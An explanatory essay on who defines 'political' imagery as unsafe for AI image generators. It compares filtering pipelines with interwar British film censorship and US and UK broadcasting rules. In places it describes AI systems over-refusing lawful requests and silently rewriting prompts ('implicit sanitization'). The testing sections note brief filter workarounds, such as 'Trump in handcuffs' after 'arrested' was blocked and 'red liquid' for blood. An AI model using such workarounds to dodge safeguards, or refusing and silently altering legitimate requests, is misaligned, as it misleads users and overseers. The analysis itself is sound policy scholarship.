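# Who decides that political imagery counts as unsafe for generative models

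## How image generators refuse requests, and what counts as political

An image generator is an AI model, or a product built on one, that makes pictures from a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products make 4 billion images a week. Developers, meaning the companies that train the models or run the products, publish usage policies on what customers may do and build filters that refuse some requests. The filters cover sex, gore and self-harm, as well as some pictures of politicians, ballots, protests and political events. The purpose of the political filters is much harder to state, because the same picture of a president in handcuffs could be a fraud, a joke, a campaign advert or a frame from a film storyboard.

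In March 2023, when an indictment of Donald Trump in New York looked close, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative journalism site Bellingcat, asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of police seizing the former president outside a building much like Trump Tower. Higgins posted 50 of the results on Twitter. BuzzFeed News reported that some viewers took them for photographs of a real arrest, that Midjourney appeared to have banned Higgins, and that the word "arrested" no longer worked in prompts on the platform. Nobody disagreed about what the pictures showed, but interpretations of them differed. Higgins had found them funny and claimed no deeper purpose, the website Infowars presented them as a journalist's fantasy, and Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think it is*, covered them for the Associated Press as a sign of a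 new era of disinformation.

### Where a request can stop

Suppose someone types a plain version of Higgins's prompt, "police arresting Donald Trump in New York". The request can fail at five points. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is old by now but useful here, because OpenAI listed the parts of its system one by one. (A system card is a developer's document on a model's risks, safeguards and test results.)

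The earliest filtering happens before training, when a developer removes pictures from the data a model will learn from. A model that has seen few pictures of something tends to draw it badly. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered out graphic sex, graphic violence and some hate symbols. It did not list politicians among the filtered material, and an early version of the model could reliably draw public figures, so this stage does not block the Trump request. OpenAI's broad filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model worse at drawing women, and the company moved to narrower filters. A broad filter for politics would presumably remove a lot of ordinary news and history too.

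The next step is to check the prompt. The crudest check is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words. Midjourney's included "arrested", but The Decoder found that "Trump in handcuffs" still worked after the ban. OpenAI's outside testers found the same weakness in DALL·E 3, where "red liquid" could stand in for blood and a few hints could stand in for a famous name. Blocklists can also overblock, which means refusing requests the rule was never meant to catch. Users complained that "arrested" has plenty of innocent uses, and one cancelled a $50-a-month subscription over the ban. The ban also applied regardless of who was asking. When the news agency AFP requested a picture of Trump's arrest, apparently to test the ban, Midjourney refused and cited the word. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text or picture is to break a rule, does somewhat better.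 It can consider the whole request, so it may catch "Trump in handcuffs" even though the word "arrested" is missing.

A prompt that passes may still be altered before it reaches the image model. In ChatGPT, a language model writes the text that DALL·E 3 receives, and OpenAI used this step both to add detail and to remove the names of public figures. "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician". If our request were rewritten the same way, the user would get a picture of an unnamed politician being arrested instead of a refusal. OpenAI conceded that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 comparison of commercial models, uses the term "implicit sanitization" for the same technique in Google's Nano Banana Pro, whereas ByteDance's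 Seedream 4.5 tends to either block a request or let it through unchanged.

Chat models can also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter, because developers train them to decline certain ones. ChatGPT, for example, would sometimes refuse to write an image prompt. Newer training makes refusing harder to distinguish from rewriting. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that reasons before it draws, which OpenAI trained to turn a forbidden request into a permissible picture. Before any filtering, thinking mode produced rule-breaking images 6.7% of the time on prompts OpenAI had designed to provoke violations, compared with 22.0% for the standard mode.

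The last check is on the finished image. OpenAI added an image classifier for public figures to DALL·E 3 partly because the early model sometimes drew celebrities the prompt hadn't named. If the Trump prompt gets past the earlier checks, the classifier can still recognize his face and block the image.

OpenAI published one breakdown of how many requests each of these stages refuses. It took 500 prompts from early users that seemed likely to produce public figures and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which includes the check on the finished picture, refused another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced a picture without one. Many of the prompts were less explicit than "draw Kim Jong-un", so some of the refusals may well have affected users who had no public figure in mind.

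Combining the checks catches more rule-breaking pictures. In the Images 2.0 tests, the prompt check alone flagged 77.2% of them, the image check alone flagged 87.3%, and the two together flagged 96.1%. Each check also adds mistaken refusals, but OpenAI did not report how many. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can leave out these checks, leaving only the restrictions the developer built in through training.

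### From the written rule to the working one

Engineers have to turn the published usage policy into a word list, a classifier or a set of instructions for a language model before an image generator can enforce it, and each version can change which requests are refused.

What counted as "racy" in OpenAI's product, meaning nudity and sexual content, depended on a Microsoft model and on where a few engineers set a threshold, as well as on the words of the policy. By OpenAI's account, the team needed many labelled images to train its classifier. It first ran a text filter over the prompts and gave each image the label of its prompt, but prompts that looked unsafe often produced harmless images. The team then ran the images through a Microsoft service that scores raciness. It found the service's yes-or-no results unreliable, so it used the underlying scores and chose its own cut-off after people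 had checked 1,024 images by hand.

Raciness is visible in an image, but whether a picture of an arrest deceives anyone depends on the caption, the audience and the day's news. A classifier that processes only the image has none of this information.

Written instructions avoid some of the problems with labelling. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model now checks requests against policy before they reach the image generator. But a developer can revise such instructions quickly, and people outside the company may never learn of the change. OpenAI also reported that its evaluations had shifted from matching images to a list of categories to judging the real risk of harm. That seems sensible, but it makes any list of categories a weaker guide to what the system will refuse. The card's results table has a row for "Political" with no definition and puts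 fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", so an image of Trump's arrest could fall under either.

### Five kinds of political picture

Part of the trouble is that "political imagery" lumps together at least five things, and a rule against one may not touch the others.

Likenesses of politicians are the easiest political images to write a rule about, because the rule doesn't have to mention politics. OpenAI's rewriting removed both Kim Jong-un from a beach scene with a ukulele and the basketball player LeBron James from a horse race. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reports a narrower rule, aimed at two candidates in one election. Such rules may be meant to prevent deception, but they may equally be meant to prevent the use of people's likenesses without consent, which is a concern for athletes as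 much as for presidents.

Images of the voting process may not show any politicians, so a filter that looks for politicians would pass a realistic photograph of ballots in a skip, even though it could mislead voters about a count. Ballots also appear in harmless images, such as those in leaflets on how to fill in a ballot paper.

It can be hard to say what counts as false in generated pictures of protests and historical events. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card includes, under disinformation, a generated picture of a large crowd of climate protesters with banners in a city, as an example of a fictitious event. Any generated picture of a protest is fictitious in this way, including one made for a school textbook. It becomes a lie when someone presents it as a record of a real protest. A January 2026 PolitiFact fact-check of AI images about Venezuela covered a Facebook post of this sort, which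 had two images and a caption about Americans marching against the war in New York while Venezuelans celebrated in the streets.

Campaign material such as posters and adverts may contain nothing false, so a developer who restricts it has a concern other than accuracy, perhaps mass-produced persuasion or appearing to help one side.

Satire is the hardest to protect because it usually needs a recognisable politician doing something that never happened. That also describes a deepfake, a realistic synthetic picture or recording that people could take for genuine. Higgins's series went on to show Trump breaking out of prison and gloomily eating burgers in what looked like a McDonald's. Few people would believe the burger picture, but a ban on likenesses blocks it along with the pictures of his arrest, and rewriting the prompt to show "a politician" eating burgers removes the joke.

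### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Developers use "unsafe" for content that is unlawful, deceptive, offensive or merely awkward for business. These categories call for different decision-makers. Legislatures decide what is unlawful, their answers differ between countries, and courts can often review them. Content can offend without deceiving anyone, as when some people want a cartoon removed even though everyone knows it is a cartoon.

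Whether a generated image deceives people depends heavily on how it is used. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and fake pictures of him in custody spread immediately. Euronews (2026) found one of them in posts in Spanish, Italian, French and Polish. The official account of Chega, a Portuguese far-right party, shared a picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft, as did the party's founder, and several online outlets presented it as a real photograph. PolitiFact found the invisible watermark of Google's image tool in a fake picture of the capture. Maduro really was in custody, so viewers who took the picture as real were right about the arrest but wrong about the evidence for it. It is not obvious how serious that is. A filter that checks only the prompt cannot distinguish this case from one in which no arrest has happened.

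"Unsafe" can also mean commercially awkward, which is the meaning developers have least reason to advertise. A lawful, honest picture can still bring bad press or anger a government. When The Decoder tried Midjourney in 2023, the generator could make pictures of Putin, Trump, Merkel and Biden, but the name "Xi Jinping" was blocked. A fake of Xi is not plainly more deceptive than a fake of Putin, so the risk of deception probably doesn't explain the difference.

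### What rare deception does to a filter

Even with a clear definition, a filter makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends on how common forbidden requests are. In this invented example, users send 10,000 political requests, 2% of them deceptive, and a filter blocks 90% of the deceptive requests and 15% of the rest. The right-hand column shows the results for the same filter when 20% of the requests are deceptive.

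| Invented example, 10,000 political requests | 2% deceptive | 20% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive requests | 200 | 2,000 |
| Deceptive requests the filter blocks | 180 | 1,800 |
| Deceptive requests it misses | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Legitimate requests the filter blocks | 1,470 | 1,200 |
| All blocks | 1,650 | 3,000 |
| Share of blocks that are overblocking | 89% | 40% |

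If a share *p* of requests is deceptive, and the filter blocks a fraction *t* of deceptive requests and a fraction *f* of the others, the overblocking share is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*). With this filter, mistaken blocks outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than one request in seven is deceptive. If 2% of requests are deceptive, the developer would have to cut the share of other requests blocked by mistake from 15% to about 1.8% to get the overblocking share below half.

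The invented rates are plausible. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the final DALL·E 3 classifier for racy images caught 88.1% of the racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. At those rates, 85% of the blocks in the 2% case would be mistakes. If one in a thousand of 4 billion weekly requests were political (another invented figure), the filter in the table would block roughly 590,000 legitimate requests every week.

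The actual share of deceptive requests is much harder to find. Fewer than 2.6% of requests in OpenAI's early DALL·E 3 trial led to pictures of public figures, which suggests that political deception is a tiny part of overall traffic but does not show how large a part of *political* traffic it is. Tests with deliberately bad prompts cannot measure that share either, and OpenAI warns that its own adversarial results do not reflect ordinary use. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reran disinformation tests on six generators and found real safety improvement at only one company. Those results are evidence about the fakes that get through, but a filter that misses many fakes can also refuse many cartoons.

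An overblocking share of 89% does not prove that a filter is bad, because one convincing fake on the eve of a vote might do more damage than a thousand refused cartoons. Somebody still has to decide how many mistaken refusals are acceptable to prevent one such fake, and the same four questions can be put to whoever decides, whether a film censor, a broadcasting regulator or a software company.

Who decides? For the word "arrested" it was a private company, within days of some embarrassing publicity.

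A usage policy only partly discloses what counts as political, since the working definition is in the word lists, thresholds and instructions used to enforce the policy.

In a very simple test using the names of five leaders, The Decoder found that Midjourney did not apply its rule evenly.

To appeal a refusal or ban, a user needs at least a stated reason for the decision and someone with the power to reverse it. Higgins could say only that Midjourney appeared to have banned him, and the company did not immediately respond to BuzzFeed News.

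## Film censors who barred political controversy

Britain's main film censor, the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC), was a private body that the film industry set up in 1912 and funded through fees on the films it examined. Between the wars, the Board treated political controversy as a reason to cut a film or refuse it a certificate, usually before the British public had seen it. A developer with a "political" filter similarly applies a loosely defined category before publication and on its own authority.

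### Why the industry censored itself

The Board owed its existence to a fire regulation. Early film stock burned easily, so the Cinematograph Act of 1909 required cinemas to hold a licence from the local council. A court ruled the next year that licence conditions could cover more than safety, and councils began to use them to control what cinemas showed. Distributors then faced hundreds of possible censors, and by 1932 there were roughly 700 licensing authorities. The historian Jeffrey Richards, in *Controlling the Screen*, calls the Board's founding an act of "self-preservation", because conflicting local verdicts threatened the industry's finances.

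The Board had no legal power of its own. In 1914 only 24 of more than 500 authorities had accepted it as their censor. Hansard (1938) records the Home Secretary, Samuel Hoare, telling Parliament that most councils by then let a cinema show a film only if the Board had passed it or the council itself had expressly agreed.

An arrangement like this gives censors reason to be cautious. Refusing a film by mistake cost one producer some money, but passing one that started a riot could have ended the whole scheme. If councils had stopped trusting the certificate, distributors would again have needed hundreds of separate decisions, or Parliament might have created a state censor. In November 1937 an MP asked for a public censor, objecting that the trade appointed and paid the existing one. Hansard (1937) records Hoare's reply that the system worked very well on the whole.

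### Forty-three reasons to cut a film

The Board had no written code. The closest thing to one dates from 1916, when its new president, T. P. O'Connor, gave a public inquiry a list of 43 grounds on which examiners had cut films in the previous few years. The BBFC's history reprints the list. Most of the grounds concern sex, crime, drink or religion, but three cover a good deal of politics: any mention of "controversial politics", dealings between employers and workers, and scenes that might lower the public's opinion of prominent people or institutions.

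Other entries on O'Connor's list protected Britain's allies, the King's uniform and the reputation of British officers in India. Read literally, the list rules out a drama about a strike and a comedy about a cabinet minister. But O'Connor was summarising past cuts, so producers could learn from it what examiners had disliked but not what they would accept. Although the list was informal, the Board still worked from its broad principles in 1939, according to the BBFC's *WW2 films* (2020).

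The Board applied the political grounds most openly to Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin*, a Soviet film about a naval mutiny. According to BBFC's *Battleship Potemkin*, the Board refused it in September 1926, a few months after the General Strike, on the principle that films should not address "political controversy". The distributors then used their only route of appeal, asking the London and Middlesex county councils for permission to show it locally. Both refused, officially because of the violence. People pointed out at the time that cuts could have dealt with the violence, and nobody had tried any. The distributors stopped asking after a visit from the Metropolitan Police. The Board passed the film uncut in 1954 for audiences of 16 and over.

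The Board could reject a film that broke none of its rules. In 1935 the MP Dingle Foot complained that it had refused one because Fascists might cause disturbances at screenings, although by the Board's own account the film broke no rules. By that reasoning, anyone willing to threaten trouble could get a film banned. The Home Secretary saw no grounds for an inquiry (Hansard, 1935).

Lord Tyrrell, a former ambassador who became the Board's president in the 1930s, warned cinema owners in June 1936 about "the creeping of politics" into films. Papers Past's *Film Censor's Warning* records his speech, in which he said that nothing was more likely to arouse the passions of the British public than religious or political controversy on the screen. No film had yet dealt with a burning political matter, he said, but foreign producers were showing an interest, and he wanted the owners to say what they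 would do when such films arrived. The following year, in a remark that historians often quote, he took pride in the fact that no film then showing in London dealt with any of the burning questions of the day. He could have meant unemployment, rearmament or the Spanish Civil War, among others.

### *Love on the Dole*

That record depended partly on stopping films before studios made them. From around 1930 the Board invited British studios to send in scripts, and its readers reported on what would cause trouble. Submission was voluntary, but a studio that ignored a bad report risked paying for a film it could not show. *Hitchcock on Censorship* (The Manchester Guardian, 1938) reports that Alfred Hitchcock told an interviewer he had wanted to film the General Strike, but that the Board vetoed the idea as soon as his production chief asked.

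The best-documented refusal concerned *Love on the Dole*, Walter Greenwood's 1933 novel about a Lancashire family in the Depression. The stage version was already a hit when the Gaumont British studio sent it to the Board in March 1936. *Five Producers, Four Directors and Two Stars in Search of a Picture*, on a website about Greenwood's work, quotes the two readers' reports. Colonel Hanna called it "a very sordid story in very sordid surroundings", objected to the swearing and thought that scenes of mobs fighting the police "might easily be prohibitive". Miss Shortt found too much of "the tragic and sordid side of poverty" and would not allow the ending, in which the heroine, Sally, sells herself. A second company submitted the same text in June, and Hanna reread it but did not change his mind.

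Neither reader mentioned politics, so it is unclear whether the refusal was political. One historian, Stephen Constantine, has argued that the story was not even radical, since it blames no class and calls for no revolution, and that middle-class audiences liked it for its respectability. *Propaganda for Democracy* (2006), a study of the film's history, counters that it was still a stark criticism of government indifference. Better evidence of a political motive is that the Lord Chamberlain, who censored plays, had passed the stage version in 1934 without major difficulty, even though it had the same coarse language and prostitution. The audiences were different, and most film historians think the film censors feared the effect of unorthodox ideas on the large working-class public that went to the cinema.

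The way the ban ended also points to politics. In February 1940 Greenwood was still being told that the film was "most undesirable" for the duration of the war. Soon afterwards the Board's secretary, J. Brooke Wilkinson, summoned him and his co-writer, Ronald Gow, and told them to write a screenplay without delay because of a tip from someone "higher up". Gow said this was because American newspapers had been reporting that Britain had banned a workers' film, which looked bad for a country fighting for freedom. *The Film of Love on the Dole (1941)*, on the same website, notes that Gow told the story only in 1984 and reports finding no such American headline. Unemployment had also fallen steeply by then, which made the subject safer, and the finished film opened with captions that placed the misery in the past. Even so, it is hard to see how a purely moral objection to Sally's fate could give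 way to a tip from above.

The Board was only partly to blame for the delay. A year before the first submission, Gracie Fields, then one of Britain's biggest film stars, said that film executives would not let her play Sally because the story was "too political". Greenwood turned down other offers because producers wanted a happier ending. The film companies may have been acting partly on ordinary commercial taste and partly on guesses about what the Board would say. Such self-censorship produces no refusals to count, so the Board's records understate its influence.

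### Whose controversy counted

A seemingly neutral rule against controversy tends to favour whoever is in power, because a film that accepts the government's policy does not look controversial. Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, made roughly this charge in a Commons debate in December 1938, recorded in Hansard as *Censorship and Restriction of Liberty*. He said the Board had stopped *Threat to Gibraltar*, about Fascist ambitions in the Mediterranean, and had cut *Inside Nazi Germany*. It had also cut *Spanish Earth* for suggesting that Germany and Italy were intervening in Spain. In every case, Mander said, the cuts removed criticism of the government or of Fascism and left in whatever suited official policy.

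This is an opponent's list, not a sample of the Board's decisions. Mander also relied on informants he would not name, and withdrew one allegation about the press when Hoare denied it. But Hoare's general denial that political considerations had influenced the Board is no more convincing. In January 1939 he called the Board "entirely independent" of the Home Office, according to Hansard (1939). It may have been independent of ministers, but it had not claimed to be free of political considerations when it refused *Potemkin*.

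Mander thought the government seldom had to ask. In his view, the Board guessed what ministers would find acceptable, and its unofficial status was "extremely convenient" because ministers could disclaim its decisions. Informal pressure also worked without the Board that autumn, when a Paramount newsreel shown during the Munich crisis carried interviews with two journalists who attacked the government's policy towards Hitler. The government raised the newsreel with the American ambassador, who spoke to the Hays organisation, which ran Hollywood's self-censorship. The organisation then spoke to Paramount, which removed the interviews after a day. The Chancellor of the Exchequer confirmed this in Parliament.

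Producers had no higher body to appeal to. An MP proposed one in April 1937 but received only a non-committal answer (Hansard, 1937). In law, councils could overrule the Board on a finished film, but they could do little for a producer whose script had been rejected, since there was no film to show them. Bad publicity for the Board sometimes helped more. In 1936 the Board delayed a short peace film as controversial, and by Mander's account press coverage then got it into cinemas throughout the country.

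### What American courts required of a censor

Several American states gave the job of censoring films to public officials. In 1913 Ohio passed a law that barred films from being shown until a state board approved them. A film distributor challenged the law as a violation of free speech and lost. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote for the Supreme Court in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) that showing films was "a business, pure and simple", and not part of the press. For the next 37 years film-makers had no constitutional protection against such boards.

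The court abandoned that view in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the licence for Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* as sacrilegious, and the justices ruled that films communicate ideas and that the First Amendment protects them. They did not abolish prior restraint, the American legal term for censorship before publication. The state may punish some speech after publication, but prior restraint prevents the public from seeing the work and judging the censor's decision, so courts presume it unconstitutional unless the government can justify it.

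Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, tested that presumption by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board. The state admitted that the film was harmless and would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway. Justice William Brennan's opinion for the court in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards that any film censorship system must have.

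In Maryland, an exhibitor whose film the board refused had to start a court case and persuade the judges that the Constitution protected it. Brennan instead required the censor to prove that the film was unprotected, so doubtful cases are now decided in the film's favor. This safeguard also limits the grounds on which a censor can object. A board could try to prove that a film was obscene, because obscenity lay outside the First Amendment. O'Connor's political grounds would have failed, because controversial politics lies well within it.

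The censor's refusal must not be final. Within a short period fixed in advance, the board must either issue a licence or go to court itself, and any ban in the meantime may only preserve the existing state of affairs. Maryland set no deadline for its board, and a refused film could not be shown during the appeal. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule strictly and found that the 50 to 57 days Chicago allowed itself before going to court was too long.

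A court must also decide promptly. In the one reported Maryland case with known dates, the first ruling took four months and the final victory took six. By then, an exhibitor may have missed the best time to show the film. Brennan pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. It gave the parties a hearing within a day of their joining issue and a decision within two days of the hearing.

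Brennan required these safeguards because a censor's business is to censor, so a board is likely to care less about free expression than a court does. He noted that Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. There were only three, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they expected to win, so this is weak evidence of how often the board was wrong. The cases nobody appealed are more worrying, since, as Brennan observed, an exhibitor's stake in a single film may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Justices Douglas and Black wanted no film censorship at all, however speedy, but Maryland amended its law to add the safeguards and kept its board.

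### How far the comparison goes

*Freedman* does not bind OpenAI or Midjourney, and would not have bound an American version of the BBFC, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private organizations. Image generators resemble the British case more than the American one mainly because a private body decides before publication, partly to keep governments and the press from doing something worse to the industry, and does not have to prove anything to a judge. Brennan's point about small stakes applies even more strongly to image generators, since hardly anyone will fight over one image.

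The Board's reading of scripts roughly corresponds to checking a prompt, and its viewing of finished films to running a classifier on the finished image. But examiners could consider a whole film's story and tone when deciding whether to certify it. A prompt filter processes only a sentence or two, and an image classifier processes a single picture without its caption.

Some of the people who made the Board's decisions could be identified, and MPs could criticise Tyrrell and Brooke Wilkinson in Parliament. This openness was limited. The Board kept its first examiners' identities secret, and in 1945 it still refused to tell the journalist Lesley Blanch how many members it had or how it worked (*Red Tape and Blue Pencil*, 1945). Historians can read Hanna's reports, although these were internal documents that outsiders learned about only gradually. When a classifier blocks a prompt, by contrast,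 the user may get no reason, and there may be no written reason for historians to find.

The biggest difference is that users of image generators have more alternatives than filmmakers did. Without a certificate, a British producer could not show a film in nearly any commercial cinema in the country, and *Potemkin* was shown mostly in private screenings for film societies and workers' groups. Someone whose request Midjourney blocks can try another generator, run an open-weight model at home or use ordinary editing software. The large developers would gain the Board's power only if they all refused the same pictures and open-weight models disappeared or fell far behind.

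## How broadcasting law treats political content

British film censors treated political controversy as a reason to keep a film off the screen. Broadcasting law singles out almost the same category of material but usually permits it with conditions. In the United States and Britain, a station may broadcast political material, and sometimes must, but it then has obligations to the opposing side. Some laws impose outright bans, mostly on paid political advertising. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against two of these bans and accepted a third.

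### Equal time for rivals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforces a rule that Congress first passed in 1927 and that is now section 315 of the Communications Act, *Candidates for public office*. If a station lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must give every other candidate for that office an equal opportunity. People call this the equal-time rule, although rivals get comparable time and placement rather than an identical slot. Section 315 doesn't require a station to give any candidate airtime in the first place, but a separate provision requires stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access.

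"Use" can include any appearance in which viewers would recognise the candidate, even a nonpolitical one. In 1976 the FCC decided that stations showing Ronald Reagan's old films would have to offer his rivals airtime. Like an image generator's ban on politicians' faces, the rule applied because of who was in the picture, regardless of the message. The FCC's remedy was more airtime for other people, but a station could avoid providing it by not showing the films.

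The same incentive applies to interviews. If six people are running and a talk show gives one of them ten minutes, the other five can claim up to fifty minutes in total, so the easiest way to comply is to invite no candidates.

In 1959 the FCC applied the equal-time rule to news footage of Chicago's mayor, at the request of a fringe candidate named Lar Daly. Congress responded within months by exempting four kinds of "bona fide" (genuine) news: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate appears only incidentally, and live coverage of news events. It also suspended the rule for the 1960 presidential race, which let the networks broadcast debates between Kennedy and Nixon without the minor candidates. The exemptions made political journalism practical but somewhat disadvantaged the outsiders whom the rule had helped most.

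Section 315 also requires stations to keep a public record of requests to buy airtime for messages about a candidate, a federal election or a national legislative issue. The record must show whether the station accepted or rejected each request, and the station must keep it for at least two years. No American law requires an equivalent record of the prompts that an image generator refuses.

### Why stations may not edit candidates

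A. C. Townley ran for the Senate in North Dakota in 1956. Two rivals had already spoken on the station WDAY, so Townley was entitled to reply. He used the time to accuse them and the Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a Communist soviet in the state. WDAY broadcast the speech uncut because section 315 gives stations "no power of censorship" over what candidates broadcast under it. The union sued the station for libel.

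In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a station may not remove defamatory material from a candidate's speech, and that nobody can sue the station for leaving it in. Justice Hugo Black's reasons apply to many filters. Even courts find it hard to decide whether a statement is libellous, and a station would have to decide during a campaign. If stations were liable for mistakes, they might cut "all remarks even faintly objectionable" to be safe. A station that disliked a candidate could use libel as a pretext for censoring them. A court could not correct a wrongful cut before the election was over.

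Felix Frankfurter, writing for the four dissenting justices, agreed that WDAY could not have cut the speech, but pointed out that Congress had removed an explicit grant of immunity from the 1927 bill. He thought the court should not restore that immunity. Black thought it unconscionable to punish a station for doing what federal law required.

The protection extends to images that many viewers find revolting. In 1992 Daniel Becker, a congressional candidate in Georgia, ran television adverts with graphic pictures of aborted foetuses. The FCC let stations move such adverts to hours when fewer children were watching. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in *Becker v. FCC* (1996), partly because its decision gave candidates a reason to censor themselves to avoid a worse time slot. Advocacy groups lack this protection, so a station can refuse their adverts or demand changes.

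### The fairness doctrine and its chill

Section 315 covers only candidates, but the fairness doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, covered issues. It required stations to cover matters of public importance and to do so fairly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*. Those matters could include a dispute over a nuclear plant as well as an election. According to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*, lawmakers worried that the three big networks, NBC, ABC and CBS, could use their hold on the audience to set a biased agenda.

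The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania radio station, and the FCC had ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply. The justices reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could make licence holders share their frequencies. They ranked the audience's right to hear a range of views above the broadcaster's right to express its own, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications notes in *Fairness Doctrine*. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the court threw out a Florida law that gave candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The justices did not accept the argument from Florida's side that a few owners' dominance of the press justified telling editors what to print.

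The obvious objection to the fairness doctrine was that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, describe the prospect of giving opponents free time as a tax on controversial speech. A station could meet its duty to be balanced by covering as little controversy as possible, and the separate duty to cover important issues was harder to enforce. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court had called this danger speculative but left room to reconsider if it proved real.

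In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine chilled speech. Much of its evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the doctrine. The FCC abolished it in 1987. The Heritage Foundation's *Back to Muzak?* quotes the commission's reasoning that broadcasters play the same role as the printed press and should have the same freedom from government. A federal appeals court let the repeal stand without deciding whether the doctrine had been unconstitutional.

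Radio programming after the repeal is better evidence than testimony. News, talk and public affairs programming grew sharply, as one would expect if the fairness doctrine had been suppressing it. But music listeners were moving from AM to FM at the time, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. The doctrine probably suppressed some coverage, but we cannot tell how much from the radio figures.

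### Talk shows and the equal-time rule in 2026

The exemption for news interviews leaves a lot to the FCC's judgment. In 1960 the commission refused to exempt Jack Paar's late-night show. It exempted ABC's daytime talk show *The View* in 2002 and Jay Leno's interviews in 2006, and broadcasters came to assume that similar programmes were exempt too.

The FCC (2026) rejected that assumption on January 21. Its Media Bureau said that each past exemption covered only the programme that requested it, and that the bureau had seen no evidence that any current television talk show would qualify. The bureau applies a three-part test: whether the programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether producers choose guests for their newsworthiness or for partisan purposes. Anyone can check whether a programme is regularly scheduled, but the last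 part requires officials to judge a producer's motives.

The FCC argues that stations received a valuable public resource, the airwaves, and should not use it to tilt an election. In a further notice in May, it added that the equal time rule doesn't forbid any interview and only gives rivals comparable time. Critics object that the FCC enforces the rule selectively. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, pointed out that the January notice addressed talk shows on television but not on radio, although section 315 covers both. Talk radio leans heavily conservative and late-night television does not, so the omission is hard to accept as neutral. Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, recall that Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, accused *Saturday Night Live* of breaking the law with a Kamala Harris appearance in 2024, even though NBC had offered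 Donald Trump equal time.

Talk shows soon changed how they handled candidates. The host Stephen Colbert said CBS had told him not to air an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, but CBS denied this. The interview appeared on YouTube and drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. Carr then announced an investigation of *The View* over its own Talarico interview. Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show has booked fewer candidates since February.

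In May, ABC asked the FCC to confirm the 2002 exemption for *The View*. The public sent more than 77,000 comments, most of which supported the show, according to ABC (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). The Future of Free Speech (2026) and other civil liberties groups warned that reopening the 2002 ruling would chill coverage of the midterm elections.

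ABC also faced a more serious threat in April, when the FCC ordered eight of its stations to apply years early to renew their licences. The order came shortly after a joke by the host Jimmy Kimmel infuriated Trump. Carr attributed the review to concerns about discrimination in the company's diversity programmes. On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked it as probable retaliation for protected speech, writing, "This is not a close case." She refused a broader order against informal pressure, according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). Her order did not settle whether *The View* is exempt.

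By then the elections were over. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that ABC's lawyers told the court *The View* had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the vote and Kimmel's Talarico interview had also gone to YouTube. Talarico won anyway, but a less famous candidate could not count on millions of people looking for the interview online. ABC had a published rule, a known decision-maker and a court to appeal to, but viewers still could not see the interviews on television. Black had worried in 1959 about this kind of delay.

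### Britain balances programmes and bans adverts

British broadcasters must show "due impartiality" on political and industrial controversy and on current public policy. The Communications Act 2003 sets out this duty, and the regulator, Ofcom, enforces it through its Broadcasting Code. Broadcasters use these subjects to decide where a programme needs another point of view, whereas film examiners treated much the same subjects as grounds for cuts.

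"Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. It can sometimes supply the missing view in a linked programme. In 2024 Ofcom found that GB News had broken the rule with an hour-long programme in which an audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The questions were unscripted, but nobody pressed Sunak on his answers, and the channel had not adequately presented other views.

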